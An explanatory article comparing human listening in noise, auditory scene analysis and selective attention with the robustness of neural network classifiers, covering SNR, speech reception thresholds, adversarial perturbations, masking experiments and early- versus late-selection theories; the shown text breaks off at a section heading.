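# Human perception in noise and selective attention, compared with the robustness of neural networks

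## Three kinds of disturbance: noise, competing sources and computed perturbations

Speech usually reaches the ear mixed with traffic, music and other people's talk, and photographs can be blurred, grainy or badly lit. People still recognise the words and objects. Neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, now recognise them too. Researchers study the robustness of both people and networks, meaning how well they recognise things when the input is disturbed. Robustness depends heavily on the kind of disturbance.

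In *The cocktail party problem*, a 2009 primer on hearing, McDermott uses the spoken sentence "She argues with her sister" to show how a crowded room affects speech. If static is added to the recording, both people and speech recognisers, the systems that turn recorded speech into text, miss more words as the static gets louder. Static is random, carries no message and isn't designed for a particular sentence or listener. On some tests of this kind, speech recognisers can now tolerate more noise than people can.

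When the disturbance is a second talker instead of static, it is itself speech. Nothing in the combined sound marks which parts came from which talker, so a listener has to separate the voices and then decide which one to report. The voice to report is called the target, and the other is the distractor. People with normal hearing can usually cope with one distractor, but there is a limit to how many they can handle. A speech recogniser built to transcribe one talker tends to have more trouble, and may return the distractor's words or a mixture of the two sentences.

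The third kind of disturbance is the adversarial perturbation, a faint signal added to speech to make one particular recogniser return a different text. Every sample of the signal is computed from that recogniser's inner workings. A person still hears the same sentence, perhaps with a little hiss.

These disturbances differ in what they depend on. Static depends on nothing in the scene. A rival talker's speech depends on that talker's own message and has the same kind of structure as the target. The computed signal depends on the recording and on the network under attack. Images have the same three cases, but researchers group random grain with blur, compression and similar damage as corruptions, meaning degradations that nobody designed against a particular model. A competing object in a picture usually hides part of the target, whereas competing sounds add together.

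Computed perturbations are used to make adversarial examples, which Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) define in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* as inputs designed to cause a mistake. The definition does not require that people answer differently from the machine or that the change be invisible, though both requirements are commonly assumed. Either one would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition. For a photograph, they count as a mistake any answer that differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture, on the assumption that a small change does not alter the true class.

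Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, distinguish two kinds of adversarial input. Some are slightly altered versions of ordinary inputs, such as a piece of music that a recogniser takes for a command to call the emergency services. Others are apparent nonsense, such as garbled sound that a recogniser accepts as a valid command. A garbled command can sound very strange to a person, so it is a poor guide to what faint perturbations do.

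### Measuring the disturbance and the errors

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal relative to the power of everything else, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal power. At −6 dB the noise has about four times the power of the speech, and at −10 dB it has ten times. At +20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. McDermott mixed the target sentence with one, three and seven other talkers, set roughly as if each spoke as loudly as the target from twice the distance. In open air, doubling the distance cuts the power to a quarter, so the target is at about +6 dB with one such talker, +1 dB with three and −2 dB with seven.

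SNR measures how much energy the disturbance has relative to the speech, whatever the disturbance consists of. Static and a competing voice can do quite different damage at the same SNR. Both can drown out the speech (energetic masking), but a competing voice can also be confused with it (informational masking).

The share of words a listener gets right rises along an S-shaped curve as the SNR improves. The speech reception threshold (SRT) is the SNR at which a listener or a machine gets half the words right, so a lower SRT is better. Audiologists can measure it with the French matrix sentence test. Every sentence in the test has the same five slots (a name, a verb, a number, an object and a colour) with ten options for each, so context does little to help listeners guess the words. The noise stays at a fixed level while the SNR changes from sentence to sentence, depending on how many words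 the listener has just repeated correctly. *Predictors of Speech-in-Noise Understanding in a Population of Occupationally Noise-Exposed Individuals* (2024) gives the norm for this test as −6 dB, which means that a typical listener still repeats half the words correctly when the noise has four times the power of the speech.

An SRT depends on the test as well as the listener. In *Development and evaluation of the Digit Triplet Test in Swahili language* (2025), the mean SRT was −10.3 dB when each correct digit scored a point and −8.9 dB when only a fully correct triplet did. A gap of about this size is expected, because if errors are independent, a listener must get about 79% of the digits right to get half the triplets right. Near that test's threshold, a 1 dB change shifted the score by about 20 percentage points, so a difference of 1.4 dB matters. Comparing a machine's SRT on one test with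 a human SRT from another is therefore risky.

Engineers more often report the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser turns "She argues with her sister" into "She argued with sister", one of the five words is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 40%. Added words can take the WER past 100%. A recogniser that gets all five words right but also writes down six words from the distractor has a WER of 120%, although it would score 100% on a test that counts only correct target words. With competing talkers, a WER of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half the words were right.

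Perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any single pixel or audio sample may change. Image researchers usually state it on the 0-to-255 scale that ordinary image files use for brightness. With ε = 8, a pixel at 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. SNR compares average power instead, but ε can be converted to SNR in simple cases. If every pixel moves by 8 and the image's brightness values have a standard deviation of 64, the image has 64 times the power of the perturbation, an SNR of 18 dB. Random noise at that level would be mild.

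### What a trained classifier computes

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. One second of speech is a list of 16,000 numbers at a common sampling rate.

The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple fixed function to each sum (often one that replaces negative values with zero), and passes the new list on. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a score of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and no other classes, "cat" gets a probability of about 73%, and the program answers "cat".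 A speech recogniser repeats a similar process along the recording, with letters or pieces of words as its classes, and assembles a likely text from the results.

The weights in those sums come from training. The training program runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct labels more probable. It finds that direction from a gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast that probability would change if each weight alone changed a little.

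An attacker can apply the same calculus to the input, keeping the weights fixed and computing how fast the "dog" score changes as each input number changes. If the slope for one pixel is 0.002, brightening that pixel by five steps raises the "dog" score by only about 0.01. But the gradient gives a slope for all 150,528 numbers at once, and the sign of each slope shows whether to raise or lower that number. Because the slopes change as the image changes, attackers commonly take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

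Elsayed and colleagues write the task as a minimisation. Given an image X and a chosen wrong class, find the altered image X′ that minimises

−log P(wrong class | X′), with the largest change to any pixel equal to ε.

Making this quantity small is the same as making the wrong answer probable. Computed perturbations do much more harm than random noise of the same size, roughly because the noise is not chosen to reduce this quantity and its effects on the score largely cancel out.

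The attack requires the network's weights or a substitute for them, and nobody has the equivalent for a human brain. To test people, experimenters therefore compute a perturbation on networks and check whether it transfers, meaning that it also works on an observer it was not computed for.

### What a fair comparison needs

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that when a person and a network get different scores on a test, we may learn little from the difference until the experimenter has ruled out the test itself as its cause. He borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A baby who drops a toy may know that things fall but have poor control of its hands.

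People and the network need to be tested on the same stimuli. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, require exactly the same images for every observer and recommend a fresh random order for each person, because people, unlike networks, get tired. Even the same image file can produce different stimuli. Firestone points out that some perturbations are too small to change the brightness by even one step on an ordinary 8-bit screen. The network still receives these perturbations as numbers, but the screen doesn't show them to the person. The choice of stimuli can also bias the test. If experimenters pick the smallest image fragments that people can still recognise and then test a network on them, the test favours people because the fragments were selected using human performance.

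Response options also need care when comparing people with networks. A standard image classifier must pick one of its labels, so it cannot answer "a pattern of grey bars", as a person might. Geirhos and colleagues gave people 16 everyday categories. Their networks had 1,000 narrower classes, many of them breeds of dog, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the narrow classes within each everyday category. For speech, Lepori and Firestone object to treating free transcription as the only measure of what a person has heard. Someone who cannot transcribe a garbled message may still be able to tell it from non-speech, or choose its last word from two options.

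Time is harder to match. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) note in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that a network that processes a still image in one pass has no viewing time. Experimenters therefore have to choose one for people and state it. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues used about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. They chose a brief glimpse partly because it leaves the brain little time to send signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, which makes it more like a network that runs in one direction only. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) varies the viewing time, using 40 milliseconds, 150 milliseconds and no limit. For speech, the equivalent choice is whether a listener hears the sentence once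 or may replay it.

Short exposures help in testing whether people and networks process an image in similar ways. They are less suited to testing which of them would read a damaged road sign correctly, because a person's ability to take a second look is part of what is being tested. Differences in experience cause a similar problem, which no experimental design fully removes. Funke and colleagues observe that people come to the laboratory with a lifetime of visual experience, while a network usually has only its training set. Networks also differ from one another in this respect, since some have trained on the type of noise used in the test and others have not.

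Finally, a comparison needs a human baseline drawn from more than one person. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, criticise a claim that a classifier had exceeded human performance on images when the human baseline was a single annotator. They ask researchers to report how many people took part, how they recruited them and how much those people varied.

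The baseline should also cover how far people agree with each other, because that limits how far a model can agree with them. Where ten people split five to five between two answers, a model that gives either one will match exactly half of them. Agreement needs a correction for chance as well. Suppose two observers each get 80% of the images right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so they will match on 68% by chance alone. If they actually match on 84%, they have covered half the distance from 68% to 100%:

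κ = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

This is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues use to compare two people, two networks or one of each. Zero means no more overlap than chance would give. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain that two equally accurate observers would be expected to score 0.5 if one copied half of the other's responses and answered independently on the rest. They also caution that two observers of very different accuracy cannot score high, however alike their methods, and that even 400 trials leave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide. Scores also vary between pairs of people, so *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses the average over all 45 pairs in a panel of ten as its human ceiling.

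We can't answer whether networks are less robust than people without specifying the disturbance, the task and the people being compared. For static, we could ask at what SNR a given recogniser gets half the words of a five-word sentence right, and at what SNR adults with normal hearing do so after hearing the sentence once. If a second talker replaces the static, the question must also specify how the listener and the machine learn which voice to report. For a computed perturbation, it must specify the perturbation's size and the network the attacker computed it against, because a perturbation computed against the machine being tested targets that machine and not the human listeners.

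## How listeners separate the sounds in a mixture

When two people talk at once, their sound waves add together in the air and each ear receives only the sum. If a(t) and b(t) are the pressures that the two voices would produce on their own at time t, the ear receives

m(t) = a(t) + b(t)

and the listener has to work out a(t) or b(t) from m(t). The equation alone can't settle this. A pressure of 5 could be 3 + 2, 4 + 1 or 7 − 2, and the same is true at every other moment, so almost any waveform could be the first voice, provided that the second makes up the difference. Knowing that exactly two people are talking doesn't help.

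A second ear provides more information about the mixture, but not enough to determine the separate sounds. McDermott notes that engineers can often recover the sounds when they have as many microphones as sources, because each microphone picks up a different blend. People have only two ears, yet they regularly cope with more than two sources. They can also pick out the singer in an old mono recording, which has no information about location. Listeners must therefore rely on knowledge of what sounds are usually like.

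### From the ear to auditory scene analysis

The cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, splits sound by frequency because different places along it respond to different frequencies. Its output resembles a spectrogram, a plot of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. Researchers often divide this plot into tiles, each covering a narrow band of frequencies for about 20 milliseconds.

Speech has most of its energy in relatively few tiles. *Auditory Object Formation and Selection* (Shinn-Cunningham, Best and Lee, 2017) points out that most of each voice therefore remains audible when two equally loud voices are mixed. Working out which tiles belong together is harder, because the tiles of one voice are scattered among those of the other. For example, the vowel in "It's" has three separate bands of energy. Three different sources could have produced them, but the bands start and stop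 together and combine to sound like a vowel, so they are much more likely to have come from a single voice.

The psychologist Albert Bregman named this process auditory scene analysis and worked out many of the rules that people follow in grouping sounds. People use some of these rules to group sounds that occur at the same time, such as the frequency bands of a vowel, and others to link successive sounds, such as the syllables of a sentence, into what he called a stream. The rules all work because sounds from one source tend to vary together in ways that sounds from unrelated sources rarely do.

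### The grouping cues

Common onset is one of the strongest cues for grouping sounds that occur together. Listeners tend to group frequencies that start or stop together into one sound, even when the frequencies are far apart. They also tend to group frequencies that get louder and softer together, mostly at rates below about seven times a second. This range suits speech, because English syllables typically last between 100 and 450 milliseconds. Experimenters can measure the effect of onset by changing when one component of a complex tone begins. A slightly mistuned component that starts with the others shifts the pitch of the whole tone. It shifts the pitch less if it starts at a different time, and listeners then tend to hear it as a separate event.

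Harmonic relations are another cue. When a person's vocal cords vibrate 120 times a second, the voice has energy at 120 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and at multiples of 120 Hz, such as 240, 360, 480 and 600 Hz. A second voice at 200 Hz has energy at 200, 400 and 600 Hz. A listener who hears both at once can sort most of these frequencies into two series, although 600 Hz fits both. People tend to hear each series as a single sound with one pitch, and the grouping can break down when a component doesn't fit the series. Shinn-Cunningham and colleagues rate this cue as weaker than shared changes in loudness. It also helps little when two voices have the same pitch.

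To link one syllable to the next across a silence, which neither cue can do, listeners rely on continuity. Successive sounds that are similar in frequency, pitch, timbre or location tend to join into one stream. In the classic demonstration, a high tone alternates with a low one. People hear one sequence when the tones are close in frequency and two when they are far apart. When the tones are far apart, people also become worse at judging the timing between a high tone and its low neighbour. This is good evidence that streaming changes what people hear and isn't just a way of describing it. At intermediate separations, the same tones can switch from one stream to two and back over several seconds.

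Continuity can also mislead listeners. In one experiment that Shinn-Cunningham and colleagues describe, listeners had to report target words that shared one feature, such as location, and ignore simultaneous distractor words. They made more mistakes when a target word's pitch matched that of the next distractor word, even though pitch was irrelevant to the task.

Listeners make little use of differences between the ears when grouping simultaneous sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and is usually somewhat louder there. But if several frequencies start and stop together, people tend to hear one sound even when the timing and level differences place the frequencies in different directions. Shinn-Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the brain gives these differences little weight because echoes and other sounds often distort them, while rhythm and harmonic structure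 are distorted less. Location matters much more for linking successive syllables.

Grouping also affects how well listeners can judge where a sound comes from. People find it hard to judge the direction of a high tone that switches on and off with a low tone. If the experimenter first plays a series of identical low tones, listeners group the low tone with that series and hear the high tone separately. They can then easily judge the high tone's direction, although the high tone has not changed.

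Most of this evidence comes from experiments with tones and other simple sounds, often designed so that the cues conflict. In ordinary speech the cues usually agree, so listeners rarely have trouble grouping the parts of a syllable they can hear. They have more trouble following one talker from syllable to syllable while another person is talking.

### Audible speech that listeners still confuse

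Distractors that cover the same parts of a target voice can interfere with it to different degrees, so a rival voice does more than drown out parts of the target. Kidd and Conroy (2023) report in *Auditory Informational Masking* that playing each of a distractor's words backwards greatly reduces the interference, although the reversed speech covers the target about as much as before. A distractor in a language that the listener doesn't understand may also interfere less. These differences point to informational masking, since the target's audibility hardly changes.

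In *Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of two simultaneous talkers*, Brungart (2001) varied how alike the two voices were. Listeners did best when the target and the distractor were of different sexes, worse when they were of the same sex, and worst when one person had recorded both. Once the target was quieter than the distractor (below 0 dB), scores generally levelled off, and in some conditions they rose substantially as the target got fainter. This doesn't happen when the distractor is noise. A difference in level helps listeners tell two voices apart, which can outweigh the loss of audibility.

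*Isolating the energetic component of speech-on-speech masking with ideal time-frequency segregation* (Brungart, Chang and colleagues, 2006) measured the two kinds of masking separately by removing one of them. Nine listeners heard sentences of the form "Ready Baron go to blue five now", with eight possible call signs, four colours and eight numbers. They had to report the colour and number that went with "Baron" while one, two or three other sentences played at the same level. The same person had recorded all the sentences in a mixture, and both ears received the same signal, so the listeners had no help from differences in voice, loudness or location.

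The researchers had the separate recordings, so they could compute which sentence had more energy in each tile. They then deleted every tile in which the distractors were stronger and played the rest. If a listener can't extract the target from a tile that another sound dominates, this removes no usable part of the target. It also removes nearly everything that could be mistaken for the target.

With the full mixture, listeners got both words right in about 50% of trials with one distractor, 25% with two and 12% with three. After the deletion they scored close to 100% in all three cases, so the target had been audible enough in the full mixture. With one distractor, a listener who heard both sentences perfectly and picked one at random would also score 50%.

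The mistakes support the same explanation. When the researchers put the distractor's tiles back, almost all the wrong answers were the colour or number from the distractor's sentence. When they deleted more and more of the target, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other options, as they would be if listeners were guessing.

A follow-up that replaced the distractors with noise found a much smaller effect. Deleting the noisy tiles let listeners get the same score with a target about 2 to 5 dB fainter. Kidd and Conroy cite a later experiment that did the reverse, starting with target fragments that listeners could understand half the time and then restoring the rest of the mixture. The target had to be about 4 dB stronger to make up for restored noise and about 30 dB stronger to make up for restored speech.

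These figures come from tests that make confusion unusually likely, because all the sentences have the same form. Brungart and colleagues acknowledge that four colours and eight numbers are easy to recognise from fragments, so drowning out probably matters more with a larger vocabulary. Brungart, Iyer and colleagues write in *Interactions between listening effort and masker type* that a single irrelevant talker usually does less harm than noise at the same SNR, although they suspect that separating the voices takes extra effort. A voice leaves gaps that steady noise would fill, and listeners can use those gaps if they can tell the voices apart.

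### Listening in the gaps

Glimpses are the moments and frequencies at which the target stands out from the background. In *A glimpsing model of speech perception in noise*, Cooke (2006) tested whether glimpses could account for how well people understand speech. He adapted a speech recogniser to identify consonants from incomplete input, gave it only the glimpses, and compared its results with those of listeners in twelve kinds of background. The proportion of time-frequency tiles in which the target could be glimpsed predicted intelligibility well.

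The noise experiment by Brungart and colleagues shows how much gaps in the noise can help listeners. It compared steady noise with noise that rose and fell in level like a recorded sentence. In steady noise, the target was completely inaudible below an SNR of −15 dB. In the fluctuating noise, listeners still scored above chance at −27 dB, when the noise had about 500 times the power of the speech. SNR is an average over the whole sentence, so it can be very low even though the speech briefly rises above the noise.

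They also varied how clean the glimpses were. Two sets of recordings kept exactly the same tiles, but the tiles in one set were noisier. Listeners did almost equally well with both, which suggests that the pattern of tiles containing speech matters more than fine detail within each tile.

Glimpses can't be the whole explanation, because a listener must still assign each fragment to the right source. Cooke, Tang and Toth (2016), in *From macroscopic to microscopic glimpse-based models of intelligibility prediction*, examined collections of words that people had misheard in noise. Listeners had often incorporated part of the background sound into the word they reported. A model that counts only the audible pieces of the target can't predict such mistakes.

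### Filling in what is missing

Listeners can sometimes hear a sound as continuous even when part of it is missing. If a brief, loud noise occurs during a steady tone, people hear the tone continue through the noise, whether or not it does. With speech, listeners also use their knowledge of language to fill in the missing part.

For *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Warren recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city". He cut out 120 milliseconds containing the first "s" of "legislatures", along with parts of the neighbouring sounds that might have identified it, and spliced in a cough of the same length. Twenty students listened. Nineteen said that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. Nobody could say exactly where the cough had occurred, and half placed it outside the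 word. Replacing the cough with a tone gave similar results. Warren called the effect phonemic restoration, after the phoneme, the unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another.

Warren and Obusek (1971), in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, repeated the experiment with separate groups of 20 listeners and played the sentence four times to each group. The table gives the percentage of listeners who thought the inserted sound or silence had not replaced any speech.

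| What replaced the speech | First hearing | Fourth hearing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cough | 95% | 95% |
| Loud tone | 100% | 95% |
| Loud buzz | 75% | 100% |
| Soft tone | 90% | 70% |
| Soft buzz | 90% | 85% |
| Silence | 65% | 30% |
| Longer cough, replacing "gis" | 90% | 95% |

Warren initially reported that the illusion didn't occur when silence replaced the sound. These results are less clear-cut, since 13 of the 20 listeners missed the deletion the first time they heard the gap. Repetition helped them find it but did little for people who heard a cough. None of the 20 listeners in another group could locate the missing sound, even though they knew from the start that a cough had replaced part of the sentence.

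Noise probably works better than silence because it leaves open the possibility that the speaker said the missing sound. A cough loud enough to cover an "s" would sound much the same with or without the "s" underneath, whereas a silent gap is evidence that nothing was there. Warren adds that silences are part of speech, so listeners have to notice where they fall, but coughs have nothing to do with the words. In experiments by the psychologist Arthur Samuel, restoration was stronger when the missing speech sound resembled the noise. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025) review these experiments in *Under the Hood*, which applies the same method to speech recognisers.

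The sound people restore depends on the rest of the sentence. Warren describes an experiment in which a cough came just before the sounds "ite". When the surrounding words required a verb about snarling dogs, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight". Some of the words that helped came after the cough, so the listeners can't have settled on the missing sound at the moment it was due.

Listeners might, however, hear a gap and merely infer that the word was complete. To test this, Samuel compared recordings in which noise replaced a speech sound with others in which he added noise to it. If restoration changes what people hear, they should find the two hard to tell apart. If it only affects their judgement, they may lean towards calling every word intact but still hear the difference. Samuel found a stronger effect in real words than in made-up ones, which is evidence that knowledge of words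 contributes to restoration.

Restoration can make speech easier to understand as well as smoother. When silent gaps interrupt a recording at regular intervals, filling them with noise helps listeners understand more of the words. Riener, Warren and Bashford (1994), in *Spectral restoration of speech by noise*, report a similar benefit when noise fills missing frequencies rather than gaps in time. The noise contains no information about the deleted speech, so listeners must be making better use of the speech that remains.

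Knowledge also helps listeners. McDermott observes that people understand more in noise when the words form a coherent sentence or the accent is familiar, and that they can follow a voice in a crowd more easily if they have heard it alone beforehand. It isn't clear whether this knowledge changes how listeners group the sounds or only helps them guess words from poor fragments.

### Separating voices by location

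People usually understand a talker better when the distractor comes from a different direction, an improvement called spatial release from masking. The head partly blocks sound from the far side, so one ear often has a better SNR than the other. The brain can also compare the signals at the two ears to detect speech that would be harder to hear with one ear. Both effects reduce energetic masking. A difference in location can also make two audible voices harder to confuse.

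To isolate that last benefit, researchers have divided speech into 15 narrow frequency bands and given the target and the distractor different bands, so that neither could cover much of the other. According to Kidd, Mason and colleagues in *The Role of Reverberation in Release from Masking Due to Spatial Separation*, moving the two apart still gave a large improvement. *Spatial release from energetic and informational masking* used speech with similarly little overlap and asked listeners to report two messages. Separation helped them with the quieter talker but made no noticeable difference with the louder one. Their errors suggested that separation made the quieter voice easier to hear, to group into its own stream and to attend to.

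Rooms make it harder to separate sounds because a voice reaches the listener directly and then again, a few milliseconds later, as reflections from the walls. People normally hear a single voice coming from the direction of the sound that arrives first. This is called the precedence effect, and without it, reflections from nearby walls might sound like additional talkers. The reflections can still mask other sounds.

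The precedence effect also lets experimenters change where a distractor seems to be without removing its sound from the original place. They play it from a loudspeaker in front, where the target is, and a few milliseconds earlier from another loudspeaker at the side. Listeners hear the distractor at the side, although it still comes from the front too. If this helps them understand the target, a cleaner signal is unlikely to be the main reason. With distractors of two to ten talkers, the apparent separation helps most when there are two, which fits the idea that it mainly prevents confusion. *Spatial and Spectral Factors in Release from Informational Masking in Speech Recognition* tested a third woman's voice against either two women talking or steady noise, and found that separation was particularly helpful against the speech.

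### Where separation fails

Even distinctive voices can become impossible to follow when there are too many of them. Each extra talker fills more of the gaps, as do steady noise and strong echoes. McDermott's example with seven other talkers is still partly intelligible, but he notes that a listener in such a crowd can lose the conversation by stepping back a few feet.

Differences between voices don't always help listeners separate them. In *Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of multiple simultaneous talkers* (2001), when the target was less than 3 dB stronger than each distractor, listeners usually did worse when one distractor differed in sex from the target than when all the talkers were the same sex.

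A distractor can interfere even when it is played to the other ear. In *Within-ear and across-ear interference in a cocktail-party listening task*, Brungart and Simpson played two talkers to the right ear and a third sound to the left, and asked listeners to follow one of the talkers on the right. Listeners could do this when the sound on the left was noise. When it is speech, listeners have serious trouble following the quieter of the two talkers, as Brungart, Simpson and colleagues report in *Across-ear interference from parametrically-degraded synthetic speech signals*. Even reversed speech has this effect. The sound on the left can't mask the target inside the right ear, so the interference must arise later, in the brain.

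People with hearing loss often struggle in restaurants even when a hearing aid makes everything loud enough. McDermott attributes much of this to coarser frequency analysis in the damaged ear. If each place in the cochlea responds to a wider range of frequencies, a loud sound masks more of the sounds at nearby frequencies, and the gaps in a fluctuating background become less useful. A hearing aid amplifies the target and the distractor together, so it can't restore those gaps.

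## How attention selects one source

Once listeners have separated two voices, they still have to give one priority, which is called selective attention. Since the 1950s, psychologists have argued about whether the brain discards the other voice before recognizing its words, or recognizes the words and then ignores them.

### Cherry's shadowing experiments

In the first experiment in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, Cherry (1953) recorded one person reading two passages, mixed the recordings and played the mixture to both ears. Listeners therefore could not use differences in voice or location to separate the passages. They had to repeat one passage aloud and could replay the tape as often as they liked. They separated almost everything, although they replayed some phrases 10 to 20 times. They rarely took a phrase from the wrong passage, and when they did, it tended to fit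 the sentence.

Cherry suspected that listeners relied on knowing which words are likely to follow which, so he wrote two speeches by stringing together 150 newspaper clichés, such as "we are on the brink of ruin". A word or two was enough to identify a cliché, but nothing indicated which cliché would come next. Listeners couldn't separate the speeches and reported whole clichés from both in roughly equal numbers.

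The task became easy when Cherry sent a different passage to each ear through headphones. Listeners repeated the passage in the right ear as they heard it, a procedure now known as shadowing. They got the words right, but spoke in a monotone and often had little idea what the passage was about. When Cherry asked afterwards about the left ear, they could say little more than that there had been some sound.

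He then varied the sound in the ignored ear. Each person took only one of these tests, so nobody knew what to listen for.

| Sound in the ignored ear | What listeners reported |
|---|---|
| A man speaking English | They knew it was speech, but couldn't identify a word or be sure of the language |
| A change from a man's voice to a woman's | Nearly all noticed |
| A man's speech played backwards | A few noticed something odd, others thought it was normal speech |
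| A steady tone of 400 Hz | All noticed |
| A change from English to German | They didn't notice, and assumed it was English |

Listeners noticed the pitch of the ignored sound and could tell speech from a tone, but they couldn't report any of its words. Cherry doesn't say how many people he tested. He also questioned them afterwards, so they may have recognised some words and then forgotten them.

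Another of his experiments suggests that listeners did recognise some words in the ear they were ignoring. He played the same passage to both ears, starting several seconds later in one than in the other, and gradually shortened the delay. Nearly all the listeners realised that the ignored ear was receiving the same words, mostly when the delay was between six and two seconds.

Cherry also found that attention takes time to move. He switched a single passage back and forth between the ears six or seven times a second, with a silence of up to 10 milliseconds at each switch. Listeners repeated fewer than 20% of the words. With the same silences but no switching, they repeated at least 95%, so the silences alone can't explain the failure.

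### Early and late selection

In 1958 the psychologist Donald Broadbent proposed that a filter acts early in the brain's processing of sound. He had played people three digits in one ear and, at the same time, three different digits in the other, and they preferred to report all the digits from one ear first. On his theory, the brain registers simple physical properties of every sound, such as pitch, loudness and direction, but can work out the meaning of only one stream at a time. The filter selects a stream by one of these properties, such as coming from the right, and blocks the rest. This explains most of Cherry's results. Listeners noticed the tone and the woman's voice because pitch is a physical property, and missed the German because the words must pass the filter before the brain can recognise their language.

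A year later Neville Moray found that about a third of listeners heard their own name in the ignored ear. Broadbent's filter shouldn't allow this, because the brain has to identify a name before it can treat it differently from other words. In *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem*, an experiment with 81 people, 42 noticed their own name in the ignored speech and only four noticed another name in the same recording. If their attention had just occasionally wandered to the wrong ear, they should have noticed both names equally often.

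Anne Treisman found further evidence against the early filter by having people repeat aloud a story played in one ear, then switching the story to the other ear in mid-sentence. Some people followed the story for a word or two into the ear they were supposed to ignore, usually without realising. She concluded that the filter weakens ignored speech rather than blocking it. Listeners can still recognise a weakened word if they need little evidence to identify it. They always need little evidence for their own name, and they need less than usual for a word that fits the current sentence.

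Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clearly spoken word supplies 10 units of evidence and the filter reduces this to 3 in the ignored ear. An ordinary word that requires 6 units would go unrecognised there, but a name that requires only 2 would be recognised. Both would be recognised in the attended ear, where the filter leaves all 10 units.

In 1963 Anthony and Diana Deutsch argued that selection happens much later, after the brain has identified every word in both ears. In their view, the brain then selects the most important words for awareness, memory and action. A name gets through because it matters to the listener, while the other ignored words are identified but not selected.

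The two theories are hard to tell apart by asking people what they heard, since both predict that names get through and most other words don't. Treisman and Gina Geffen therefore asked people to shadow one ear and tap as soon as they heard a particular word in either ear, which left little time for forgetting. Listeners tapped for nearly nine in ten of these words in the shadowed ear and fewer than one in ten in the other. This is strong evidence against late selection if the words were equally important in both ears. Defenders of late selection replied that the words in the shadowed ear were more important because listeners also had to repeat them.

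Other experiments found that ignored words can influence how people respond to attended ones, even when people don't report hearing the ignored words. The easiest explanation is that the brain identifies ignored words, but a brief, unnoticed shift of attention could also produce these effects.

In the mid-1990s Nilli Lavie proposed that selection can be early or late, depending on how demanding the main task is. According to her perceptual load theory, perception has a limited capacity, and any capacity the main task doesn't use automatically goes to distractors. Her evidence came from visual experiments in which people searched for a target letter while another letter appeared off to one side. They responded more slowly when the other letter stood for the wrong answer, so they must have identified that letter. They slowed down less when the search was harder.

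Load theory could explain why shadowing experiments so often pointed to early selection, since repeating speech while listening to it leaves little capacity for the other ear. But researchers have no independent measure of load, and if they call a task demanding because people ignored the distractor, the explanation is circular. Support for the theory is also less consistent in hearing than in vision.

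### Why only some people notice their own name

Moray's figure has held up well in similar experiments. A replication in the 1990s also found that about a third of listeners noticed their name. Nelson Cowan and Jan Philipp Röer later found 29% in a preregistered replication, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. Other experiments have produced figures as high as 96%.

Part of this range is probably explained by how many chances people had to hear their name. In *Are They Calling My Name?*, people followed one continuous story and ignored another that contained their name. All but one later said they had noticed it, and they could report hearing it more than once. If someone has a one-in-three chance of catching each mention, and the chances are independent, they have a 98% chance of catching at least one of ten mentions. Scalp electrodes also recorded a response about 760 milliseconds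 after the name that didn't occur after control words, so the result doesn't rest only on what people remembered.

People with lower capacity in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, seem more likely to notice their name, which suggests that noticing it is not a sign of having attention to spare. Conway and colleagues tested 80 people and compared the quarters with the highest and lowest working-memory capacity. About 65% of the low-capacity group noticed their name, against 20% of the high-capacity group. The usual explanation is that people with low capacity are worse at blocking out distractions. Röer and Cowan also found that the low-capacity group noticed their name more often, and those listeners were more likely to make shadowing mistakes when the name occurred or just afterwards.

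*Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* found no such relation and no effect of alcohol. But it compared the higher and lower halves of all 81 participants, which makes a difference harder to detect than comparing only the extremes.

Older adults with low working-memory capacity notice their names much less often than young adults with similarly low capacity, so poor blocking can't be the whole explanation. One proposal is that noticing requires both a filter that lets some ignored speech through and some unused capacity to process it, and that older adults have less capacity left over. This proposal fits Lavie's theory better than it fits a theory based on filtering alone.

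Hearing one's own name also slows people down at other tasks. In *Attention capture by own name decreases with speech compression*, people took over 100 milliseconds longer to sort words into categories when they heard their own name, while other names didn't slow them. The delay shrank over the experiment, as if people were getting used to the interruption.

Röer and Cowan also put words that made no sense in context into the ignored speech, and listeners rarely noticed them. If the brain worked out the meaning of every ignored sentence, as late selection holds, we might expect an absurd word to stand out. A supporter of late selection could answer that an absurd word in someone else's sentence isn't important enough to reach awareness.

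### What brain recordings show about the ignored voice

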